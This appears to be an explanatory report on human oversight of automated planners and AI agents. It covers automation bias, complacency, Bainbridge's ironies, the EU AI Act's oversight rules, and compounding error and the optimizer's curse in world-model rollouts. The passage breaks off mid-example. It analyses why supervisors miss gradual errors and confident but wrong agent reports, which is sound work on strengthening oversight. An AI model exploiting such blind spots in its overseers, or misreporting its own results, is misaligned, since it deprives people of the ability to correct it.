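# Automation bias, miscalibrated trust and long-horizon hallucination in the human oversight of autonomous systems

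## The basic ideas of human oversight, automation bias and world models

In human oversight, a person monitors an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. For example, an operator supervising a fleet of delivery robots exercises oversight each time she approves a route.

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across town, a trip of about an hour. Its software proposes a route along a canal path, over a footbridge and through a market square, with a predicted time for each stretch. The operator glances at the route on the map for a few seconds and approves it. The predicted time for the canal path is slightly too short. This makes the predicted arrival at the footbridge too early, at a time when few pedestrians are expected, so the software predicts a fast crossing as well. It then predicts that the robot will be crossing an empty market square at the fortieth minute, but the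 robot will actually arrive after the stalls have opened and the square is crowded. The error builds gradually, so no single stretch looks wrong on the operator's screen. The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that its human supervisor catches, and there is reason to worry that it is low for gradual errors like this one.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The operator and the robot work under what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, gave the classic account in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992). In his strict sense of the term, the human programs the computer only now and then but receives information from it continually, and the computer closes the control loop by itself. This arrangement suits distant machines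 because the fast corrections happen on board. A delay on the radio link means that the operator's instructions arrive late and she learns late whether they worked, but it doesn't make the robot swerve.

Under supervisory control, the machine may or may not have to wait for the person. If the operator has to approve each action, the robot stands still until she responds, so a lapse of attention delays it. If she monitors with a veto instead, the robot keeps going until she stops it, and a lapse lets the error through. The delivery route falls between the two, because she approves it once but that approval covers several hundred turns and crossings. After the first minute, she is in practice monitoring with a veto.

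Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale of such arrangements in 1978, and much of the later talk of "levels of automation" goes back to it.

| Level | Division of the work | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The operator steers by remote control |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options, a short list or one suggestion | The screen shows possible routes; the operator picks one and drives it |
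| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The robot leaves when the operator presses a button |
| 6 | The computer acts after a set time unless the person vetoes | The robot leaves in thirty seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only when its program triggers a message | The operator learns of the trip afterwards, if at all |
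| 10 | The computer acts with no part for the person | Nobody watches |

One number is a crude description of a real system. Later work in the same tradition splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. If the robot's software also gathers and analyses the information, the operator's only view of the street comes from the machine she is supposed to check. Her situation awareness, meaning her knowledge of what is happening in the supervised process, what it means and what will come next, then depends on the software being right.

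Carmakers use a different scale, set by the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It causes two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the robot's camera feed shows a barrier across the footbridge, but the operator misses it because no alert sounds. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, the operator approves a recommended detour down a lane even though a notice on her other screen lists the lane as closed. The slow error in the market-square route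 can lead to both. The operator makes a commission error when she approves the route at the start, and an omission error when she fails to notice the growing delay during the trip.

Complacency is checking automation less often than the situation requires. People tend to check less often after long stretches without a fault. Complacency concerns where people direct their attention, whereas automation bias concerns how they reach a judgement, but the two overlap so much that some researchers would merge them. A missed error alone does not prove complacency, because an operator with twenty robots cannot watch them all and will miss something even if she divides her time sensibly. To call her complacent, an investigator needs a standard for how often she should have checked.

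Much of the vocabulary for the resulting failures comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They called over-reliance on automation *misuse*, and attributed monitoring failures and biased decisions to it. *Disuse* is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people left in charge. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

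Human operators are prone to both over-relying on automation and under-using it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, that earlier research had often found both. This makes remedies harder to judge, since a measure that simply makes people more suspicious may reduce missed errors but increase needless interventions.

Trust is an attitude, whereas over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting output that the person should have rejected or checked. A tired operator with a queue of robots may approve a route that she does not much trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.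 A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about whether people would catch an error.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Trust is miscalibrated when the two differ. Researchers have described calibration in different ways. In 1994, Lee and Moray described it as the correspondence between a person's trust, which is an attitude, and the automation's capability, while Bauhs and Cooke related users' reliance, which is a behaviour, to the system's reliability. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of "appropriate trust" in later work.

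The words "in the case at hand" matter because trust can be accurate on average and wrong for a particular task. Lee and See distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the automation can do. Suppose the robot's software gets 99 of every 100 short routes right and 80 of every 100 hour-long ones, and nine trips in ten are short. An operator who expects 97 good routes in 100 is almost exactly right about the fleet as a whole, but she trusts the software far too much on an hour-long trip. Months of mostly short trips will have given her little reason to find this out.

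### Planners, world models and rollouts

The robot's software contains a planner, a system that proposes or chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. To choose well, a planner has to predict where each sequence would lead. An ordinary route finder does this with a map and fixed speeds. Other systems use a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. The planner tests candidate sequences in the world model and keeps the one with the best predicted result.

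Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) acknowledges this and defines one as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, built with limited computing resources. It also discusses the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's classification of world models into renderers, which generate pixels; simulators, which predict changes of state; and planners, which propose actions. For questions of oversight, it is clearer to keep planners separate from world models, because a bad plan can come from a bad prediction or from a bad choice among good predictions, and the supervisor would have to look in different places to find the fault.

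The team also points out that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator for control if it fails to track hidden parts of the scene or the effects of actions. An operator who judges a plan by eye can see that the video looks realistic but may miss these failures.

A rollout is a multi-step prediction made by feeding a model's own outputs back into it. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which evaluates world models, sets it out formally: the model receives a starting state s₀ and a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and returns a sequence of predicted states. If f stands for the world model and a hat marks a prediction, the first three steps, taking one action at each, are

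ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₁)
ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₂)
ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₃)

The first line starts from something the robot has observed, but every later line starts from a prediction, so any mistake in ŝ₁ carries into ŝ₂ along with any new mistake the model makes. This growth of prediction error over a rollout is called compounding error, and how fast it grows depends on the model and the environment. A robot can limit the damage by taking fresh observations along the way and starting a new rollout from where it actually is. This helps the operator less, because they approved the hour-long rollout at the outset.

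An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out many steps with tools and little human direction. It might spend an hour on a fault in a company's software, reading and editing files, running tests and writing a report. Its steps are real rather than imagined, and it may not contain a separate world model, but it takes its earlier outputs as input, much as a world model does when it predicts many steps ahead. At step 50, the agent may still be working from a wrong conclusion it wrote down at step 5.

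### What "long-horizon hallucination" means

Writers on world models borrowed the word "hallucination" from research on language models, where it usually means factually incorrect text. "Long-horizon hallucination" has no settled definition. Some authors apply the idea to rollouts of world models and others to long runs of AI agents, and they do not always mean the same failure.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) defines hallucination in world models as output that is "fluent and visually plausible, yet decoupled from reality", and separates three forms. In perceptual hallucination, the model misreads the scene before it predicts anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future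 hardly changes when the actions change, so the model behaves like a video generator instead of a simulator. In scene-diverging hallucination, the model predicts something physically implausible during a multi-step rollout, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang treat this last form as more specific than ordinary compounding error.

A supervisor watching the Pong rollout could spot the jump. The wrong maze is harder to catch because it looks normal unless the viewer compares it with the real one. *MEND* (2026) describes a still harder case. Many world models predict in a latent space, an internal code of numbers, and the predicted code can be numerically plausible while representing a scene that never happens. The effect on accuracy grows with the length of the rollout, and nothing flags the error until the true future is known. *Latent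 World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) names hallucination and loss of stability as basic difficulties of long rollouts. It also notes that the field still lacks a common way to connect how good a long prediction looks with how often a vehicle using it would crash or leave the road.

Research on agents uses "hallucination" more broadly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, includes fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work, and contrasts a chatbot's single wrong statement with agent errors, which often span several steps. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of agents, gives a more exact definition, in which an action is a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. This definition is workable for a single step, but it measures faithfulness to the agent's context,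 which may itself be wrong. An agent that follows a false entry in its own history could pass the test at that step while drifting further from the facts.

In this report, long-horizon hallucination means a prediction, plan or report that has departed from the facts over many steps while still looking plausible. Examples include the robot's timetable and an agent's confident report on a repair that did not work. The definition excludes the jumping ball and isolated false sentences. Its boundary is somewhat soft, because what looks plausible depends on what the supervisor knows and what her screen shows.

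### Oversight in law and company practice

Many people depend on operators to catch errors, and the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the details. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, decline to use the system, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also requires that they be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the possible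 tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

Article 14 does not set a rate at which operators must detect errors. A provider could make an operator fully aware of automation bias, and she could still miss the same errors as before. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the provision for placing the duty mainly on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the operator's employer largely controls her workload.

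The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

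The delivery robot might not be directly subject to either date. If it counts as machinery, the same amendment moves it from the Act's main high-risk regime to the machinery regulation. Under that regulation, the Commission must adopt safety requirements that reflect the Act's, including those on human oversight, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Companies also rely on human supervisors. Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file, which puts them at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale until the user turns the prompts off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But they also reported that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.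 Longer runs give the supervisor more to check, and she has to correct any errors the agent does not recover from by itself.

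## Why people stop checking automation that is usually right

An operator who checks every route from a reliable planner will find nothing wrong almost every time. She then checks less, or checks and still misses an error when one occurs. Psychologists and engineers have attributed this to the limits of her attention, to her weakening grasp of the process, and to a reasonable judgement about how to spend her time.

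### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, begins with the tasks that automation leaves to people. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, above all monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

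Automation makes both tasks harder. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, but this skill fades with disuse. An operator who has only watched for months may make the plant oscillate around its target, and then cannot easily tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections. He also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up. An operator answering an alarm doesn't have that time, and he needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

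Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

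She thought another difficulty was more serious. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was too poor to make the decisions.

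Bainbridge also described how automatic control can hide a slow failure. A controller compensates for each small deviation, so operators can't see the trend until it is too late to correct. Suppose the delivery robot speeds up a little after every late stretch. The operator's screen shows no delay until the robot reaches its top speed. On this account, supervisors should miss gradual faults in self-correcting systems more often than sudden breakdowns. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

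Her paper bases its argument on earlier studies and industrial experience and contains no new measurements. The half-hour limit comes from research on dull watchkeeping tasks, so an operator with varied work may stay attentive longer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. An agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can review them, which recreates Bainbridge's real-time problem. The user also has to approve one request after another and may stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Bainbridge worried that plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, but the problem is worse with agents because a person who gives an agent unfamiliar work may never have had the skills to do it. The paper is a position paper that relies on other people's studies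 and users' own reports.

### Out of the control loop

The engineer Mica Endsley developed much of the theory of situation awareness. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris used it to explain the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who take over from automation tend to perform worse than people who were in control all along. They pointed to lower vigilance, poorer feedback from the system, and the change from an active to a passive role.

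The change from operating to supervising matters most for slow errors. An operator predicts the result of each action and can compare it with what happens. If she steers the robot along the canal path herself, she expects to reach the footbridge at a certain moment and notices when she doesn't. If she only watches, she may make no prediction, so nothing surprises her. The theory therefore implies that even an attentive supervisor can be slow to notice a problem and to understand it. A slow error first affects her forecast, which can already be wrong while every current reading is normal.

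A NASA presentation also predicts that higher degrees of automation bring greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. As a remedy, it proposes transparency, meaning displays that help operators maintain situation awareness. That may not be enough when the system has a good record, because the displayed reasons help only operators who read them. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) found that showing more of the reasoning did not prevent the extra misuse that came with advice that was right 90% of the time.

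### Attention, trust and rare errors

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both through attention. In their account, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and she gives it to the work that seems to need it. When she skips a check and nothing bad happens, she gives the automation even less attention the next time. If she notices a failure, she monitors it more closely, at least for a while.

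In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, competing tasks cause operators to miss faults, so an operator with nothing else to do should monitor fairly well. The vigilance account attributes the misses to long, uneventful watching, which means she should start missing faults within the hour. Parasuraman and Manzey's account also allows for a person who looks without taking anything in, so a log showing that the operator opened the timetable is weak evidence that she checked it.

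Trust affects how much attention an operator gives to automation. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, people base trust on what the automation has done, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Trust then guides how much people rely on the automation, which determines how much of its performance they see, so someone who never uses a planner cannot learn that it has improved.

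People who rely heavily on automation can make the opposite mistake and underestimate its error rate. Suppose 2% of routes are flawed, the operator checks one route in ten, and a check finds 80% of flaws. Over 1,000 routes, she will find 1.6 of the 20 flaws on average. If she divides 1.6 by 1,000, she gets an error rate of 0.16%, less than a tenth of the true figure. She should divide by the 100 routes she checked and then allow for the flaws her checks missed, but few people do this in their heads. Sudden failures would correct her impression because she hears about them, for example when a robot ends up in a canal. But she may learn of a slow error only through a complaint about a late parcel, or not at all.

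Rarity can also lower detection among people who do look, which researchers on visual search call the prevalence effect. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling signals from noise, gives one reason for it. Suppose each route strikes the operator as more or less odd, and flawed routes seem odder on average, though the two groups overlap. She must choose how odd a route has to look before she rejects it. To keep the expected cost lowest, she should reject a route when

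(probability of this impression if flawed) ÷ (probability if sound) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where p is the share of routes that are flawed. As p falls, the right-hand side grows and she needs stronger evidence. Take two bell curves of equal spread whose averages lie two standard deviations apart, and let both kinds of mistake cost the same. With half the routes flawed, the best threshold catches 84% of the flaws. At 2% flawed it catches 17%, and at 0.5% only 5%, although her ability to tell the two kinds apart has not changed.

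The best threshold depends as much on the relative harm of misses and false alarms as on how rare errors are. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold again catches 84% of errors when the error rate is 2%, and 62% when it is 0.5%. Demanding stronger evidence is therefore a mistake only if the operator has misjudged the error rate or the relative harm. Slow errors are difficult on either assumption, because they look so much like sound plans that the two curves nearly coincide.

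### When a check pays

The same reasoning applies to the earlier decision of whether to look at all. Let p be the chance that a plan contains an error, d the chance that a check finds it, L the loss if the error goes through and c the cost of the check in time, effort and delay. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

With d = 0.8, L = 1,000 and c = 10, the operator should check only when the error rate is above 1.25%. At an error rate of 2%, a check is worth 16, which is more than c. At 0.5%, it is worth 4, which is less than c.

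Gegoff and colleagues describe older engineering models of monitoring based on much the same trade-off, in which people's attention to information depends on its expected value and the effort of getting it. Some theorists conclude that verifying advice less is adaptive when the source has a good record. But people then accept the rare wrong advice uncritically.

Gradual errors are harder to find, which lowers d. If a check finds only 30% of them, it is worth 6 at an error rate of 2%, which no longer exceeds c. Long plans also take longer to check, which raises c. If c rose to 20, the check would not be worthwhile even with d back at 0.8. An operator who follows the formula could therefore skip the plans in which errors have the most room to grow.

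In a second example, the system improves but accidents do not fall, because the operator relaxes. At first, 20 of 1,000 plans (2%) are flawed and the operator detects 80% of them, so she catches 16 and 4 pass. A better planner produces only 5 flawed plans per 1,000 (0.5%), but her detection rate falls to 20%, so she catches 1 and 4 still pass.

The totals below use the earlier costs and assume that her detection rate fell because she now checks only a quarter of the plans.

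| Flawed plans in 1,000 | Plans checked | Flawed plans that pass | Cost of checking | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 250 | 4 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 6,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The first and third rows show that the whole benefit of the better planner is saved labour. In the last row, an operator who applies the formula strictly to the better planner stops checking altogether. This gives the lowest total cost in the table but lets through 5 errors, one more than with the worse planner, even if the operator is neither lazy nor inattentive.

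The example uses figures chosen so that as many errors get through as before. With 5 flawed plans in 1,000, fewer would get through if supervisors caught more than 20% of them. Only measurement can show whether real supervisors relax that much.

### The dispute over complacency

Checking less can be the best use of an operator's attention, so it may be unfair to call it complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000. They argued that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than she would under the best possible sampling of everything she has to watch.

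Suppose an operator supervises twenty robots and spends thirty seconds on each in turn, so she checks each one every ten minutes. She will miss a fault that appears and does its damage within four minutes 60% of the time, however diligent she is. The checking schedule is a weaker explanation for missing slow errors. A delay that builds over forty minutes stays on the screen through about four checks. If she misses it every time, the cause is what each check could show her or how carefully she looked.

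*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looks for the lowest. By this measure, in data from earlier experiments, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

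That result doesn't fully vindicate the participants, who still fell short of the optimum. The standard for complacency also depends on the model. In this one, the best sampling pattern is the same however reliable the automation is, but in the checking formula, reliability can determine whether a person should check. The same person might count as complacent under one model and sensible under the other, so an investigator who calls someone complacent has to say which losses she has counted.

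Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized the concept more directly, calling complacency a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. After an accident, an investigator can easily reason in a circle, saying that the operator missed the delay because she was complacent and then citing the missed delay as evidence of her complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. For the delivery robot, that would mean reporting how often the operator opened the timetable and how late the robot was each time.

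*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to human factors engineering, the profession that had adopted it. The paper uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse, and applies the term to the profession's reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation.

Defenders of the field's concepts answered that situation awareness, mental workload and trust rest on a large body of experiments and can be measured. This is a fair reply for those three concepts, but it does not by itself justify the concept of complacency. Experimenters can measure complacency too, by comparing how often people check the automation with a stated standard, or how many faults they detect with how many they detect when doing the task by hand. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also offers a mechanism, using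 a computer model based on the principles of neural networks. The model accounts for the basic decline in monitoring and for the effects of varying reliability, task complexity and periodically returning control to the operator. Reproducing known findings is a weaker test than predicting new ones, but a working model, unlike a label, can be shown to be wrong.

Others partly agreed with the critics. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker about situation awareness, agrees that the concept would fail if it treated the person as a faulty part. It instead treats awareness as spread across people and equipment, and as something the whole system can lose. In the market-square case, the city's calendar shows when the stalls open and the planner has the arrival time. If nothing combines the two times, looking harder at the screen will not help the operator much.

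The critics are right about accident reports, where "complacency" often adds nothing to the fact that someone missed a fault. Their objection is much weaker against experiments in which researchers set a standard for monitoring in advance and count how often people check. Even in those experiments, "complacency" describes a shortfall in monitoring, which has to be explained by attention, trust or the time and effort of checking.

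### When reasonable neglect is still a failure of oversight

The checking formula assumes that the person who makes the check also bears the loss from an error. In practice the operator makes the check, while pedestrians, customers or patients bear most of the loss. Suppose the worst she faces for a missed error is a reprimand that she would pay 50 to avoid. At an error rate of 2%, a check is worth 0.8 to her and takes effort she values at 10, so it is rational for her to skip it. Over 1,000 plans she saves effort worth 10,000, but 16 more errors pass, causing losses of about 16,000 that fall almost entirely on the people the oversight was meant to protect. With these figures, she would have to bear more than 62.5% of the loss for checking to be worthwhile to her.

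Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar split for AI agents. Companies and policymakers tell users to check an agent's output for mistakes, but according to the paper, the tools to do this effectively are virtually absent. Users bear the burden of slow, weak checks, while developers, who could make the checks faster and better, do not feel it directly.

Operators may also skip checks because they rely on the wrong error rate. In the earlier example of the robot fleet, the software got about 3% of all routes wrong but 20% of the hour-long ones. Suppose a check costs 50, with d and L as before. At the fleet's average error rate, the check is worth about 23, less than it costs. On an hour-long route, it is worth 160. An operator who applies the average to every trip will therefore skip checks on the hour-long routes, where they matter most.

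A check can also have benefits beyond catching a single error. If the planner has the wrong speed for the canal path, every route along the canal will contain the same mistake, and finding it once lets the developer correct them all. Checks also show whether the error rate has changed since the last software update. Regularly checking some randomly chosen plans can therefore be worthwhile even when no single check would be, though the operator who does it may see little of the benefit.

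Sometimes a check is not worth doing, even counting everyone's losses and the value of the information it would provide. Skipping it is then the right decision, but the organisation should stop presenting the operator's approval as a safeguard. If it keeps the approval button, the developer may tolerate more errors in the belief that a person will catch them, and the public may believe the same, although everyone is relying on the planner alone.

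## How small prediction errors grow over a long plan

When an operator's approval adds little protection, safety depends on how accurate the planner's predictions are. A world model can predict the next second accurately and still be badly wrong about what will happen 40 minutes ahead. The size of that later error depends on how much error each step introduces and on whether later steps shrink or magnify it.

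### Where the error enters

Let f stand for the world model, as before, and g for the real world. The robot observes its starting state s₀ and takes action a₁. It ends up in s₁ = g(s₀, a₁), while the model predicts ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₁). Suppose the model's prediction from any true state is within a distance ε of the real outcome. Then the first prediction is off by at most ε.

In the second step, the model makes a new error of up to ε, and it also starts from the predicted state ŝ₁ instead of the robot's actual state. The effect of the wrong start depends on K, which measures how strongly the model magnifies differences in its input. If two starting states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them are at most K × d apart. The smallest K for which this holds is called the Lipschitz constant. A robot that steers back towards the middle of the path has a K below 1 for sideways errors,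 because each correction shrinks them. For delays, K can be far above 1. A robot that reaches a crossing one second late may miss the green light and wait another minute, which magnifies the delay about sixty times.

Write e(n) for the distance between the predicted state ŝₙ and the real state sₙ. To bound it, consider what the model would have predicted from the true previous state, f(sₙ₋₁, aₙ). The actual prediction lies within K × e(n − 1) of that point, and the point lies within ε of the truth. So

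e(n) ≤ K × e(n − 1) + ε

The bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + K) after two and ε(1 + K + K²) after three. After n steps the sum is

e(n) ≤ ε(Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1)

or simply nε if K is exactly 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version that also covers models that predict probabilities. The argument works with f and g swapped, so they could take K to be the smaller of the model's constant and the real world's.

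The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 1 cm.

| K | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.6 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 30 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.6 m | 11.6 m |

With K = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 10 cm, however long the rollout is. With K = 1.1, it rises from 4.4 m to 11.6 m in the last ten steps, so an operator who checks the early part of the plan learns little about the end. Halving the model's one-step error to 0.5 cm lets the rollout run only about seven steps longer before the bound reaches 11.6 m.

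These figures are worst cases, which assume that every new mistake pushes in the same direction as the old ones and that every step magnifies them as much as possible. If the mistakes were independent, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, they would partly cancel, and the typical error after 50 steps would be about 7 cm with K = 1 and 2.6 m with K = 1.1. A single K must also cover the most sensitive moment of the trip, such as the traffic light, so the bound is too pessimistic elsewhere. But real errors can come close to the worst case, and Asadi and colleagues showed that the bound is exact for some simple models, namely linear ones with no randomness. For example, a model that always predicts slightly too high a speed on the canal path makes the same mistake at every step, so its errors don't cancel.

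### From wrong states to wrong scores

A planner gives each predicted future a score and uses the scores to choose which plan to show the operator. The usual theory of such scores comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0.99 means roughly that the next 100 steps matter.

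The simulation lemma limits how badly a model can misjudge a policy's value. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, and the model's only mistakes are about which state comes next, then

|true value − predicted value| ≤ γεRmax/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is a total-variation error, the largest gap between the model's probability for any event at the next step and the true probability. If the model gives an empty square a 90% chance and the true chance is 89%, the gap for that event is 0.01. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the damage from a single wrong step, which at worst replaces full rewards at every later step with none. The second arises because the model can make such a mistake at every step. The γ in the numerator appears because a wrong prediction of the next state affects only later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this growth with the square of the horizon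 a major issue in learning models.

With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.01, no policy can be worth more than 100, and the simulation lemma allows an error of 99. With ε = 0.02 it allows 198, which is impossible. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) traced the excess to the usual proof, which counts more probability as misplaced at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. They tracked the overlap between the predicted and true distributions instead. When ε = 0.01, at least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, so at least 60% is left after 50 steps. Their bound on the value error is about 50 in this example, and they constructed a case that reaches it. A model that is wrong about 1% of the probability at each step can therefore still produce an error of about half the maximum value when used to evaluate a policy.

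The two bounds suit different kinds of error. The simulation lemma uses total variation, which ignores distance. A model that is certain of a position and misses by 1 cm therefore counts as fully wrong, just like one that misses by 10 m. This makes the first bound better for positions and arrival times, and the simulation lemma better for distinct events, such as whether the stalls are open.

### How planning selects flattering errors

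Both bounds describe the error for actions or a policy fixed in advance. A planner compares many candidate plans and picks the one with the best score, so it may pick a plan that scores well because the model overestimates it.

Suppose a planner scores 100 equally good plans, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator receives the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the most favorable error. That score is about 2.5 too high on average, according to a formula by Chen and Tyler (1999) for the largest of many random draws. The figure is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000.

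Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after the paper of that name by Smith and Winkler (2006). It weakens when the plans differ in true value. For three options of equal value, the winner's score is 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. But a route planner often compares many near-identical routes, so the true differences between them may be small. The effect also weakens when the plans share their errors. If every candidate route uses the canal path, the wrong canal speed inflates all the scores alike and doesn't affect the choice.

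Long plans make the effect worse, because their scores contain larger errors. Suppose 50 of the equally good plans are short, with score errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and 50 are long, with a standard deviation of 3. The best-looking short plan scores about 2.2 too high on average and the best-looking long plan about 6.7 too high, so the planner will usually pick a long one. A developer who tests the model on randomly chosen routes would find no bias and could wrongly conclude that the scores on the operator's screen are also unbiased.

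Searching through more candidate plans does not fix this, because it also finds more of the model's mistakes. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the harm for plans whose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. If the model has a total-variation error of ε per step, the predicted score after H steps is off by at most Hε (or 1, if that is smaller), plus any error in judging the final outcome. The plan with the highest predicted score can then fall short of the best available plan by at most twice that amount. With an error of 1% per step, the bound on this shortfall reaches the full width of the scale at 50 steps, so the result guarantees nothing.

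Prediction errors can also harm systems that learn from a model's predictions. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that train partly on real experience and partly on steps generated by a world model. Its example, BorderWorld, is a grid with a goal square and a border that the agent cannot enter. In most places the action "west" moves the agent one square west, so a neural network may predict that an agent beside the border will move into it.

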